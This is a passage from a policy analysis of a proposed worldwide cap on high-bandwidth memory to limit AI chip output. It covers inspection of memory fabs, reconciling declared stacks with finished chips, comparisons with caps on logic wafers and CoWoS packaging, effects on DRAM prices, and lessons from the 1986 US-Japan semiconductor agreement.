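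DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would need about 23 million GB of HBM, the same amount as 80,000 B300s. That is less than 1 per cent of the example worldwide cap of 2.88 billion GB used earlier. Chinese production would be a small problem for a cap at first, but it could become a serious one by 2028 if CXMT's HBM3E succeeds and the company can still get equipment. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT has probably bought enough machines to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027. AI Frontiers expects it to struggle to expand after that.

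### Lessons for a worldwide cap

AI Frontiers recommends announcing future controls with almost no warning. One government can do that, but a treaty between the United States, South Korea, China and others would take months or years to negotiate, and buyers would know about it and could stockpile in the meantime. To subtract stockpiles from the first year's quota, as suggested earlier, governments would have to count every stack in storage on the day the cap starts, including those owned by chip designers and cloud companies.

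Stockpiles could delay the effect of a cap by months. If buyers stored three months of HBM production and governments then cut output in half, the stored stacks would make up the difference for six months. But makers had sold nearly everything they could produce in 2026, so anyone who stored memory for later would leave fewer stacks for chips now. Total output would rise only if makers found ways to produce more before the cap took effect.

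The price increases in China also show how a shortage can help new producers. When memory costs several times the normal price, even a maker with poor yields can profit. A global cap would raise prices worldwide, so governments would have to restrict machines and new factories from the start, along with the output of existing producers. The 2024 rule shows how difficult this is. According to AI Frontiers, it omitted the equipment for hybrid bonding, which could become essential for HBM5, and exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands let their companies keep selling older lithography machines to China.

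AI Frontiers reports that some companies exploited the exclusion for memory attached to a processor to ship HBM that buyers could reuse, although the research firm SemiAnalysis believes this has stopped. A worldwide cap should count each stack when it leaves the memory maker, whatever it is attached to afterwards.

### Denying one country and limiting everyone

After the US controls took effect, Samsung and SK Hynix could replace their Chinese customers with American ones. Under a worldwide cap, there would be no other customers, so every maker would lose sales. The makers, and the governments that tax them, would have more reason to resist than they did in 2024.

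Smuggling would matter less under a worldwide cap than under an export ban. If a maker had declared a stack, smuggling it into China would change where it was used but not the worldwide total, which would exceed the cap only if someone produced stacks in secret. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a few factories, while export officials have to watch thousands of buyers, brokers and freight companies. CSIS notes that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

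China's government now has strong reasons to help Huawei get around American export controls, and the United States can't send inspectors into CXMT's fabs. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could enter those fabs, and China would have its own interest in checking the factories in South Korea. If it didn't join, the other countries could still withhold equipment, but they would have to estimate Chinese output from outside, with errors as large as those in the table above.

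The United States couldn't turn its existing rule into a worldwide cap by itself. The rule applies to sales to particular destinations and buyers, so it doesn't affect stacks that SK Hynix sends to TSMC for an Nvidia chip. South Korea, Taiwan and Japan would probably have to limit production under their own laws. Washington could press the South Korean makers, since they depend on American tools. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reports that both companies, which used to have standing waivers, now need annual US approval to send equipment to their Chinese plants. But if South Korea accepted a cap only under threat, it would be reluctant to host inspectors.

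### The factories and machines to inspect

Inspectors would need access to a fairly short list of factories. SK Hynix makes its HBM mainly at Icheon and Cheongju in South Korea. Samsung has its main DRAM fabs at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek and packages memory at Cheonan and Onyang. Micron's most important DRAM fabs are in Taiwan and Japan. Inspectors would also need access to CXMT in China, to TSMC's packaging plants and to any other company that joins HBM to processors.

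Inside a factory, inspectors could count the machines that HBM needs and ordinary DRAM mostly doesn't. The obvious ones to start with are those that make vias, since vias and related tasks account for 10 of the 19 major steps in making HBM, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The 2024 rule already describes the machines that etch vias as those that can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with less than 2 per cent variation.

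A rough calculation suggests, however, that etching machines would be a poor way to measure capacity. If the holes are 50 micrometres deep, etching a wafer at 7 micrometres a minute takes about seven minutes. An etching chamber that runs 80 per cent of the time could process up to 59,000 wafers a year, ignoring the time to load and clean it. If each wafer yields 400 dies of 3 GB that end up in finished stacks, one chamber could handle about 71 million GB of HBM a year, enough for 245,000 B300s, and about 41 chambers could supply the whole 2.88 billion GB.

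Machines that bond dies one at a time are a better guide because each handles much less memory. If a machine takes ten seconds per die, which is also an assumption, it could bond about 2.5 million dies a year, enough for 26,000 B300s. Makers would need about 380 of them to produce 2.88 billion GB. To secretly make an extra tenth of that output, a maker would need only about four undeclared etching chambers but 38 undeclared bonding machines.

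Inspectors would also have few suppliers of bonding machines to check. Hanmi's sales records, for example, would show how many machines SK Hynix has received. Inspectors could compare those records with the machines on the factory floor and read each machine's count of the dies it has bonded. If memory makers switched to hybrid bonding, inspectors would need a new list of machines and suppliers. If makers began bonding whole wafers, they would also need fewer machines for the same output, so each undeclared machine could produce more.

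### Whether ordinary DRAM lines could hide HBM

A DRAM fab could hide the early stages of HBM production fairly well. HBM dies and ordinary DRAM dies go through most of the same machines, and a visitor would see similar wafers in similar sealed carriers. To check for the different die layout, inspectors would need to examine the wafers or the masks used to print them, which makers regard as some of their most valuable secrets.

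Wafer records would not reveal a small amount of hidden production. For example, 4 million stacks of 36 GB each contain 144 million GB of high-bandwidth memory. If each GB displaces 3 GB of ordinary DRAM, making them would reduce the fab's output of ordinary DRAM by 432 million GB. That would be about 1 per cent of the industry's output if it produced 40 billion GB of ordinary DRAM a year. A maker could blame a loss that small on poor yields.

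The later stages, from etching the vias to testing the finished stacks, are much harder to hide, because ordinary memory for phones and PCs needs few of the same machines. But some high-capacity server memory also contains stacked dies with vias, so inspectors would have to check what each line produced rather than treat every such machine as evidence of cheating.

Every stack also needs exactly one base die, so the number of HBM4 base dies TSMC shipped would be the maximum number of stacks its customers could have assembled with them. A maker that produces its own base dies, as Samsung does, could hide them more easily, so inspectors would need to count base dies at Samsung's logic fabs as well as memory dies at its DRAM fabs.

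Makers could also prepare for the end of a cap by storing memory wafers with finished vias. This would not break a limit on finished stacks, but it would let makers assemble the stored dies quickly if the agreement collapsed. Governments could prevent this by requiring makers to declare wafers as soon as the vias are finished and by limiting how many of these wafers they store.

### Reconciling stacks with finished chips

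Counting a factory's machines shows how much HBM it could make. Inspectors could find out how much it actually made by comparing the makers' declarations with the chips that came out of packaging plants. US law already requires a similar check on a smaller scale. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* applies when an exporter sends permitted stacks to certain packaging plants in China. The exporter must check that the chips sent back contain as many stacks as it shipped. If the numbers differ by more than 1 per cent, the exporter must stop further shipments until it finds the reason. If it can't, it must report the gap to BIS within 60 days.

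BIS (2024) also created a separate licence code for these shipments, which makes them easier to identify in export records. When it wrote the rule, the bureau expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year. The exception covers slow, old memory and relies on exporters' own counts, so it shows that the paperwork is possible, but not that the paperwork would catch someone determined to cheat.

A worldwide version would use this equation:

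unexplained stacks = stacks in shipped chips + stacks lost in packaging + closing stock − opening stock − declared output

Suppose the cap is 80 million stacks of 36 GB a year, or 2.88 billion GB, and every chip is a B300 with eight stacks. The opening stock would be large even without hoarding, because at least eight weeks' production (about 12 million stacks) would always be in transit or in packaging. The next table compares a year in which makers declare all their output with one in which they hide 4 million stacks.

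| Million stacks | All output declared | 4 million stacks hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 12 | 12 |
| Declared output | 80 | 80 |
| **Available according to declarations** | **92** | **92** |
| In shipped chips | 76 | 80 |
| Lost in packaging | 3 | 3 |
| Closing stock | 13 | 13 |
| **Found by inspectors** | **92** | **96** |
| Unexplained | 0 | 4 |

In the second year, packaging plants shipped 10 million chips instead of 9.5 million, and those chips contained more memory than the makers had declared. Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance to check for missing uranium and plutonium, but here inspectors would look for surplus memory.

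Real records contain errors, so a small gap wouldn't prove that stacks had been hidden. Suppose the typical error is 0.5 per cent for declared output, 1 per cent for stacks in shipped chips, 3 per cent for each stock and 20 per cent for packaging losses. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 1.2 million stacks. Inspectors might wait for a gap of twice that size before accusing anyone. They would then detect the 4 million hidden stacks but could miss anything below about 2.3 million, which is 3 per cent of output and enough memory for 290,000 B300s.

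Repeated cheating would be easier to find. If makers hid 1.6 million stacks every year, the total gap would grow faster than the random errors and exceed the threshold in the third year. This method wouldn't work if the same error recurred every year, for example because a packager always overstated its losses.

Packaging losses are the weakest entry in the table, because a plant could report working stacks as failures and use them in undeclared chips. Inspectors could require packagers to keep failed packages until someone had examined and destroyed them. Serial numbers would help even more. If every stack had a number that a machine could read after packaging, inspectors could sample finished chips and check whether the makers had declared each stack, instead of relying only on totals. A sample of 1,000 stacks from the second year would contain about 50 undeclared ones if the hidden stacks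 were evenly mixed with the rest.

The balance fails if a memory maker hides stacks and a packager also hides chips. The packager would then need undeclared supplies of everything else. In this example, 4 million hidden stacks would go into 500,000 chips, which need a million logic dies and, at 16 packages per wafer, about 31,000 CoWoS wafers. TSMC makes most of those dies and wafers, so inspectors could check them against its records. A Chinese supply chain that made its own memory, logic and packaging would be harder to check, because a single government could influence all the companies in it.

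Governments would need the companies' private records for all of this, because public estimates such as Epoch AI's are too imprecise. Companies would object to giving inspectors data on their yields and customers, because rivals could use it. An international inspectorate could receive the full records and publish only whether they balanced.

### What existing proposals would inspect

Inspectors could fill in every row of the table above if they had access to every production stage that the treaty notes on the If Anyone Builds It website propose monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would also follow chips into data centres, to establish where they are and what they are being used for. A memory cap alone wouldn't require data-centre inspections, but they could reveal chips missing from the packagers' records.

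The AI Futures Project's Plan A, at least in Scott Alexander's account, concentrates on the companies that design and fabricate processors. Inspectors could calculate from the number of finished chips how much HBM had gone into them. But they would not know how many stacks the memory makers had produced or stored, so they would have nothing to compare that figure with. To enforce a memory cap, Plan A's inspections would also have to cover the memory makers' fabs and stacking lines.

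## Comparing the cost with caps on logic wafers and chip packaging

Governments could remove the same number of AI chips by limiting memory, logic wafers or packaging. Users would lose about the same AI services whichever part ran short. Component makers would also lose similar sales in each case, because every chip needs all three parts. Halving the number of chips would roughly halve demand for HBM, logic dies and packaging together. The four largest AI chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, so halving their output would reduce component sales by about $26 billion a year before any change in prices.

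The caps differ in how much they harm buyers of other products, how much capacity they free for those buyers, who profits from higher prices, and how easily the industry can get around each cap.

### Halving AI chips by limiting all advanced-node wafers

The four designers used about 12 per cent of the world's 3–5 nanometre wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000 out of 3.35 million. If governments halved total production and every customer lost half its supply, output would fall by about 1.7 million wafers a year. About 200,000 of those would have gone into AI chips, and the rest into phones, PCs and other products.

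Customers wouldn't share the cut equally, though, because AI chip designers can afford to pay more. Epoch AI estimates how the cost of an AI chip's components divides between the parts:

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| CoWoS packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Substrate, power delivery and other parts | 15% | about 10% |

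HBM's share of component cost in late 2025 could be from 54 to 73 per cent if the cost estimates for all the parts are wrong in the directions that shift the shares most, but logic's share would still be below 20 per cent. Doubling the price of logic wafers would raise the cost of an AI chip's components by only about 13 per cent.

AI chip designers could therefore outbid most phone companies. If they bought first, they would still get their 12 wafers out of the remaining 50, and AI chip output would not fall. Everyone else's supply would fall from 88 wafers to 38. To halve AI output, governments would then have to cut production to 6 wafers, leaving none for other products.

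The harm to other buyers shrinks as AI uses more of the newest process's output. By the SemiAnalysis estimates cited earlier, AI uses about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will use 86 per cent in 2027. The next table shows what a 50 per cent cut would remove from every 100 wafers if all customers shared it equally.

| Wafers under the cap | AI wafers removed | Other wafers removed | Other wafers lost per AI wafer |
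|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm, 2025 | 6 | 44 | 7.3 |
| 3 nm, 2026 | 30 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 3 nm, 2027 | 43 | 7 | 0.2 |

If AI companies outbid all other customers in 2027, halving their supply would require removing 57 of every 100 wafers, including all 14 that other customers would have used. Apple and Qualcomm, which together provided about a third of TSMC's revenue in 2025, would be among the customers hurt most. IFP points out that people who buy iPhones and Macs would be worse off if Apple lost capacity.

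A cap on 3-nanometre wafers alone wouldn't work for long. TSMC says its advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, so it could use many of the same machines to make 4-nanometre wafers for chips like the B300. The cap would have to cover both processes, and AI chips use a smaller share of the two combined than of 3-nanometre wafers.

### Limiting only the wafers for AI chips

A cap on AI wafers alone would remove the same 6 wafers in every 100 without taking any from other buyers. TSMC could sell the freed wafers to phone and PC companies, increasing their supply by about 7 per cent. At 3 nanometres in 2027, the cap would free 43 wafers in every 100, while other customers had been using 14. They probably couldn't use so many more at once, so TSMC would leave some lines idle or build fewer new ones.

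Defining an AI chip is difficult. US export rules have a category called "advanced-node integrated circuits", but it includes logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, along with some memory. IFP notes that this covers smartphone chips, gaming graphics processors and server processors. A cap on the whole category would have the same problem as a cap on all wafers.

HBM helps to identify a finished AI chip, but TSMC starts a logic wafer about eight weeks before it adds the memory, so regulators would have to decide from the design whether a wafer counts towards the cap. They could require a licence for each AI chip design and count the wafers TSMC prints with it, which would be fairly simple for Rubin or Google's TPU. It would be harder for graphics processors, since the same die could go into a gaming PC or a server that runs AI models. Nvidia could sell more gaming dies to data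 centres if the cap exempted them, but counting them would make gamers compete with AI companies for the quota.

A clear definition of AI wafers would be worth the effort, because every AI chip needs logic. An HBM cap could miss chips that use SRAM or phone memory, but a well-written cap on AI wafers would include them. A wafer cap would also slow pre-training directly, even if designers learned to use much less memory per chip.

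### Limiting CoWoS packaging

Halving CoWoS production would have removed about 300,000 packaging wafers from the 2025 supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of that supply, so other customers would have lost at most 30,000 wafers. After TSMC's expansion the four designers' share fell to between 80 and 85 per cent, but some of the rest was for other companies' AI chips, such as Microsoft's Maia. The direct harm to phones and PCs would therefore be nearly as small as under an HBM cap.

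A cap on packaging would also be easier to administer. TSMC runs most of the world's CoWoS lines, so inspectors would deal mainly with one company. They wouldn't need to decide what a logic wafer was for, because a package containing HBM is easy to recognise.

The disadvantage of capping packaging is that TSMC and its rivals can add packaging capacity much faster than memory makers can build fabs. Chipmakers could also get around a cap on CoWoS alone by using Intel's EMIB-T or designs with ordinary organic substrates. Governments would have to extend the cap to any process that joins a processor to fast memory, and then watch for new plants outside Taiwan.

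### Ordinary memory freed by one million fewer B300s

Making one million fewer B300s would reduce demand for HBM by 288 million GB. At a trade ratio of three to one, memory makers could use the same wafer capacity to make 864 million GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 54 million PCs with 16 GB each. This ratio is still common. In *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*, Kim reports that KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, gives the same ratio for HBM4.

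A cap on packaging or logic wafers would also free this memory, because Nvidia wouldn't need HBM for the million B300s it couldn't make. An HBM cap would likewise free logic wafers. If each wafer yields 60 good dies and each B300 uses two, the million B300s would have used about 33,000 wafers. At 500 phone processors per wafer, those wafers could instead supply nearly 17 million phones.

A packaging cap could free less DRAM capacity than an HBM cap, because designers might add memory to get more out of each permitted chip. Suppose a packaging cap reduced output from 10 million B300s to 5 million chips. If designers raised the memory on each chip from 288 GB to the 432 GB of AMD's MI455X, total HBM use would fall by only 25 per cent, and makers could produce 2.16 billion GB of extra DRAM. An HBM cap that halved HBM output would free capacity for 4.32 billion GB, because designers couldn't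 use the saved memory to improve the remaining chips.

That difference is the best argument for limiting memory rather than packaging if governments also want to help buyers of phones and PCs. However, chip designers could respond to an HBM cap by putting less memory on each chip and making more chips, so governments might need a stricter cap to remove the same amount of AI compute.

### Limits on converting HBM capacity to DRAM

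The figure of 54 million PCs is an upper estimate for several reasons. A maker can reuse the machines that print and etch memory dies, but the machines that thin and stack HBM have little use in ordinary DRAM production. The maker would also need more packaging and testing capacity, because it would produce three gigabytes of ordinary memory for every gigabyte of HBM it gave up. Some factories would be waiting for this equipment while their HBM stacking lines stood idle.

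In the abstract of a talk for the industry association SEMI, TechInsights analyst Mike Howard describes multi-year timelines for new machines, line conversions and new fabs. Switching from HBM to ordinary DRAM should be faster than most conversions because it mainly removes steps. It would still take longer than changing orders, so buyers might see little benefit in the first months of a cap.

Phones and PCs also wouldn't get all the extra memory. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will consume 50 to 70 per cent of all memory chips made in 2026. If data centres took 60 per cent of the freed DRAM, the rest would equip about 22 million PCs. But they would need less ordinary memory for AI servers if there were fewer AI chips.

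Memory makers could also leave the capacity freed by an HBM cap unused. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes the shortage mainly to AI demand but also to "deliberate supply discipline", with producers putting profit ahead of volume. If they responded to a cap by delaying new fabs, other buyers would benefit less. Governments would have to track ordinary DRAM output as well as HBM to notice this.

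Freed wafers would help phone and PC makers most if the cap began while supplies were still tight. The benefit will probably be smaller later in the decade. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* forecasts that DRAM capacity will rise by 50 per cent over 2026 to 2028.

### How much phone and PC buyers could save

The shortage has spread well beyond data centres. DRAM makes up as much as 30 per cent of input costs for phones and laptops, according to CSIS. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 per cent going into 2026, and Apple and Lenovo also blamed memory for price increases. The telecoms company Ericsson said its base stations had become more expensive to make. Nvidia reportedly cancelled all new gaming graphics cards for 2026, and the company was expected to cut output of some existing cards by 30 to 40 per cent to save memory for AI chips, according to IFP.

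The price increases have been steepest for ordinary memory. Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, collected analysts' forecasts in January:

| Producer | Forecast rise in ordinary DRAM prices, 2026 | Forecast rise in HBM prices, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 116% | 8% |
| SK Hynix | 78% | 1% |
| Micron | 54% | 22% |

A rough calculation shows how much an HBM cap could lower these prices. If the industry makes 40 billion GB of ordinary DRAM a year, as assumed earlier, the 864 million GB from one million missing B300s would add about 2 per cent to supply, and the 4.32 billion GB from halving HBM output would add about 11 per cent. Buyers can't easily change how much memory a device needs, so this calculation assumes that a 1 per cent fall in price raises purchases by only 0.5 per cent. Prices would then fall by about 4 per cent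 in the smaller case and 19 per cent in the larger one. If DRAM makes up 30 per cent of a device's input costs, those costs would fall by about 1 per cent or nearly 6 per cent.

Phone and PC buyers would therefore gain noticeably from a deep cut in HBM, but the cut would reverse only part of the 2026 increase. Carmakers would probably benefit later than other buyers. CSIS explains that they need a long time to test and approve new parts, so they can't easily switch to whichever type of memory becomes cheaper first.

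A cap on all advanced-node wafers would instead hurt phone makers. It might free some memory, but they would have too few processors to use it.

### Who collects the higher prices

A cap that makes something scarce raises its price, and whoever controls the permitted supply can keep the difference. Producers can therefore earn more by selling less. If production costs were half the selling price, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 would yield a profit of $17.5 billion. If a cap then cut output by 20 per cent and prices rose by 40 per cent, sales would grow to $39.2 billion, costs would fall to $14 billion, and profit would rise to $25.2 billion. Customers would pay $11.2 billion more for the memory they still received. With the same cut in output, any price increase above 12.5 per cent would leave producers better off.

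SK Hynix's 2026 results show how profitable a shortage can be without a quota. Ganglani reports record third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won ($78.1 billion) and a record operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.1 billion), about 80 per cent of revenue. KB Securities, which argues that investors undervalue memory makers, expects memory's share of spending on AI infrastructure to rise from 14 per cent in 2025 to 40 per cent in 2026 and 57 per cent in 2027.

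An HBM cap would raise memory makers' profits from HBM and lower their profits from ordinary DRAM. In the example where halving HBM adds 11 per cent to ordinary DRAM supply and prices fall by 19 per cent, makers would earn about 10 per cent less from ordinary DRAM. For a company that earns much more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM, that loss could outweigh the gain from scarcer HBM. The company would then have a strong reason to hold back the extra DRAM that the cap was supposed to release.

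The makers' loss from leaving HBM depends on the price of ordinary DRAM. Suppose Samsung's HBM sold for five times as much per gigabyte as its ordinary DRAM in 2025. At a trade ratio of three to one, each wafer would have earned about 67 per cent more as HBM. If prices then changed as analysts forecast, it would earn about 17 per cent less as HBM in 2026. Jishnu and Ansari still say HBM has higher margins, so the real price gap was probably larger than five to one. HBM's advantage was clearly shrinking, though, so a cap would cost the makers less than it would have in 2025.

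The cheaper the component, the more a cap would raise its price in percentage terms. Suppose scarcity raised an AI chip's value to buyers by half its component cost, and suppliers of the limited part could charge for the full increase. A cap on HBM would then raise its price by about 80 per cent, while packaging would cost more than four times as much under a packaging cap, and logic wafers nearly five times as much under a wafer cap. Phone makers would also pay the higher price if the cap covered all wafers, whereas the increase under the other caps would fall almost entirely on AI companies. The larger price increases for cheaper components would also give unauthorised producers more reason to make them.

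TSMC would benefit most from a cap on wafers or packaging. Its customers could keep some of the gain if they had already signed contracts at lower prices. Cloud companies could afford to pay more, but CSIS notes that smaller companies, universities and even some governments are less able to. Any of the caps could therefore concentrate the remaining compute in a few large companies. Governments that auctioned the quota could use the proceeds to pay for inspections or public access to compute.

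### Antitrust law

Competition law in most countries forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce. According to CSIS, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together control about 95 per cent of the world's memory supply, so an agreement among them to limit HBM would look like an ordinary cartel. They would have a much stronger defence if a law set each company's quota and punished companies for exceeding it.

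Informal pressure from a government may not protect memory makers from antitrust investigation. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm 1993) recounts that Japanese DRAM makers reduced exports to the United States in 1982 to calm complaints about low prices. They acknowledged that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had guided the cuts, then denied it the next day. American prices doubled, and a few months later the US Justice Department began investigating the companies for fixing prices and output. It eventually dropped the case.

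A cap would also require the makers to report their output, costs and plans. If they could see one another's figures, each would know when a rival was expanding production, and they could more easily keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Regulators should therefore collect the reports separately and publish only industry totals, after a delay.

### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The United States and Japan tested some of these effects in the late 1980s. According to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, the DRAM market shrank by about 60 per cent in 1985 after computer sales slowed. The price of a 256-kilobit chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. Intel and most other American makers stopped producing DRAM, and US companies accused Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad below a fair price.

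To avoid heavy duties, Japan signed an agreement in September 1986. Under it, the US Commerce Department would set a minimum price each quarter for every Japanese company's DRAM exports to America, and Japan would monitor export prices elsewhere. MITI tried to raise those prices by reducing supply. It published production forecasts as targets, and in February 1987 it told companies to cut DRAM output by 10 per cent. It had no legal power over their production, though it could delay export licences.

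Many companies ignored the guidance at first. Prices in Asia stayed below American prices, and Irwin reports stories of traders flying chips to Canada or Mexico and driving them across the border. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 could be worth more than $40,000 a trip. In April 1987 the United States put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. Japanese chip makers then followed MITI's instructions more closely.

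Computer sales recovered late that year, and DRAM became scarce. The price of a 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when buyers would normally have expected it to fall steeply. According to Flamm, US prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988.

Flamm gives three possible explanations. Makers may have underestimated demand and had unexpected trouble raising yields. MITI's guidance may have reduced production and investment. Or the companies may have used their combined power to keep supply low, possibly with help from MITI's system for sharing forecasts and monitoring prices. The first two explanations fit 1988 well, since factories were running close to capacity and couldn't quickly produce more. But in 1989 demand weakened, and Japanese companies cut output while prices were still well above the American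 minimum. Flamm considers collusion more plausible for that period because the companies had idle capacity.

The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, but their prices did not jump as DRAM prices did. Irwin attributes this to Intel and other American companies having stayed in the EPROM market, which left Japanese producers with less power over prices. Three companies now dominate HBM, so its market is more like the DRAM market in 1988 than the EPROM market.

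### Gains and losses from the agreement

Japanese companies earned about $1.2 billion in 1988 from one-megabit DRAM alone, according to market analysts cited by Irwin. He also cites a rough estimate by Hufbauer and Elliott that, overall, the agreement cost buyers $1.2 billion and gained foreign producers $835 million and American producers $260 million. By that estimate, producers received about 90 per cent of what buyers lost.

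Flamm's analysis suggests that much more value was lost. His model of DRAM production shows that a successful cartel can cost buyers far more than it earns for the producers, because some buyers go without chips they would have paid for. Hart's *Flawed policy*, a review of Flamm's later book *Mismanaged Trade*, reports that the agreement itself cost equipment makers and consumers much more than Japanese chip makers gained. The two estimates differ on how much value was lost, but in both, buyers paid for the producers' profits.

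The minimum price under the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement hurt buyers outside Japan most. It did not apply in Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign competitors (Baldwin, 1994, *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*). A worldwide HBM cap with no separate regional prices would avoid this, but the problem could return if South Korea taxed HBM exports or reserved part of the quota for its own companies.

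Irwin finds that higher prices also sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which the agreement did not cover. Goldstar and Hyundai later combined their memory businesses into what is now SK Hynix. Two of today's three leading memory makers therefore had early help from restrictions on other companies' production.

CXMT could benefit in the same way from an HBM cap that left out China, though the effects would be more mixed. CSIS describes CXMT as already the fourth-largest DRAM maker, and Apple has argued for limited use of Chinese memory to ease the shortage. If HBM were scarce, CXMT would gain more from mastering its production. But the other makers would also produce more ordinary DRAM, which would lower the price of CXMT's main product and leave it with less money to invest.

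The agreement lost political support because its costs fell on a well-organised industry. Computer companies including IBM and Hewlett-Packard formed a lobbying group in 1989, and the minimum prices ended when the two countries renewed the agreement in 1991. A panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had also ruled in 1988 that Japan's monitoring of export prices to other countries broke trade rules. Governments planning an HBM cap would need to check that the quota complied with current trade law, especially if they enforced it through export licences.

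An HBM cap would divide buyers differently from a cap on logic wafers or chip packaging. Nvidia and the cloud companies would pay more and would probably lobby against it. Phone, PC and car companies would have reason to support it, and nine of their industry associations have asked the US government to direct more of the existing memory supply to consumer products. The memory makers have warned against government intervention in prices or capacity, but they might change their position if they expected a cap to raise their profits.

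The 1986 agreement restricted memory that most computer buyers needed, so it is a closer precedent for a cap on all wafers than for an HBM cap. The main risk it suggests for an HBM cap is that makers could learn to coordinate their output while following HBM quotas, then keep ordinary DRAM scarce too. Phone and PC buyers would then lose their main benefit from the cap. To guard against this, governments could require any maker that reduced HBM to produce a minimum amount of ordinary DRAM from the freed wafers.

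### When each cap would cost least

At 2025 supply shares, a cap on all advanced-node wafers would have been by far the most harmful to other buyers. The other three caps are close enough in harm that the choice among them depends on which input is scarce, how well governments can define an AI chip, and how long the cap has to last.

| Cap | Direct loss to other buyers if AI chips halve | Who gains from higher prices | Main weakness | Cheapest when |
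|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Almost none, and ordinary DRAM supply could grow | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, or governments that auction the quota | Designers can use less HBM per chip or replace it | HBM and ordinary DRAM are both scarce, makers convert freed capacity, and the cap lasts only a few years |
| All advanced-node wafers | 44 of every 100 wafers in 2025, or about 7 at 3 nm in 2027, if all buyers share the cut | TSMC | AI companies can outbid other buyers | AI uses nearly all the covered wafers and governments can't agree on a definition of an AI chip |
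| Wafers for AI chips only | None | TSMC, or companies that hold AI wafer permits | Companies can sell AI chips as graphics processors or other products | Regulators can license chip designs, or alternatives to HBM are in mass production |
| CoWoS packaging | At most about 10 of every 100 packaging wafers | TSMC and customers with reserved capacity | Other packaging plants can expand quickly | Packaging is the scarcest input, TSMC still dominates it, and governments need a short-term limit |
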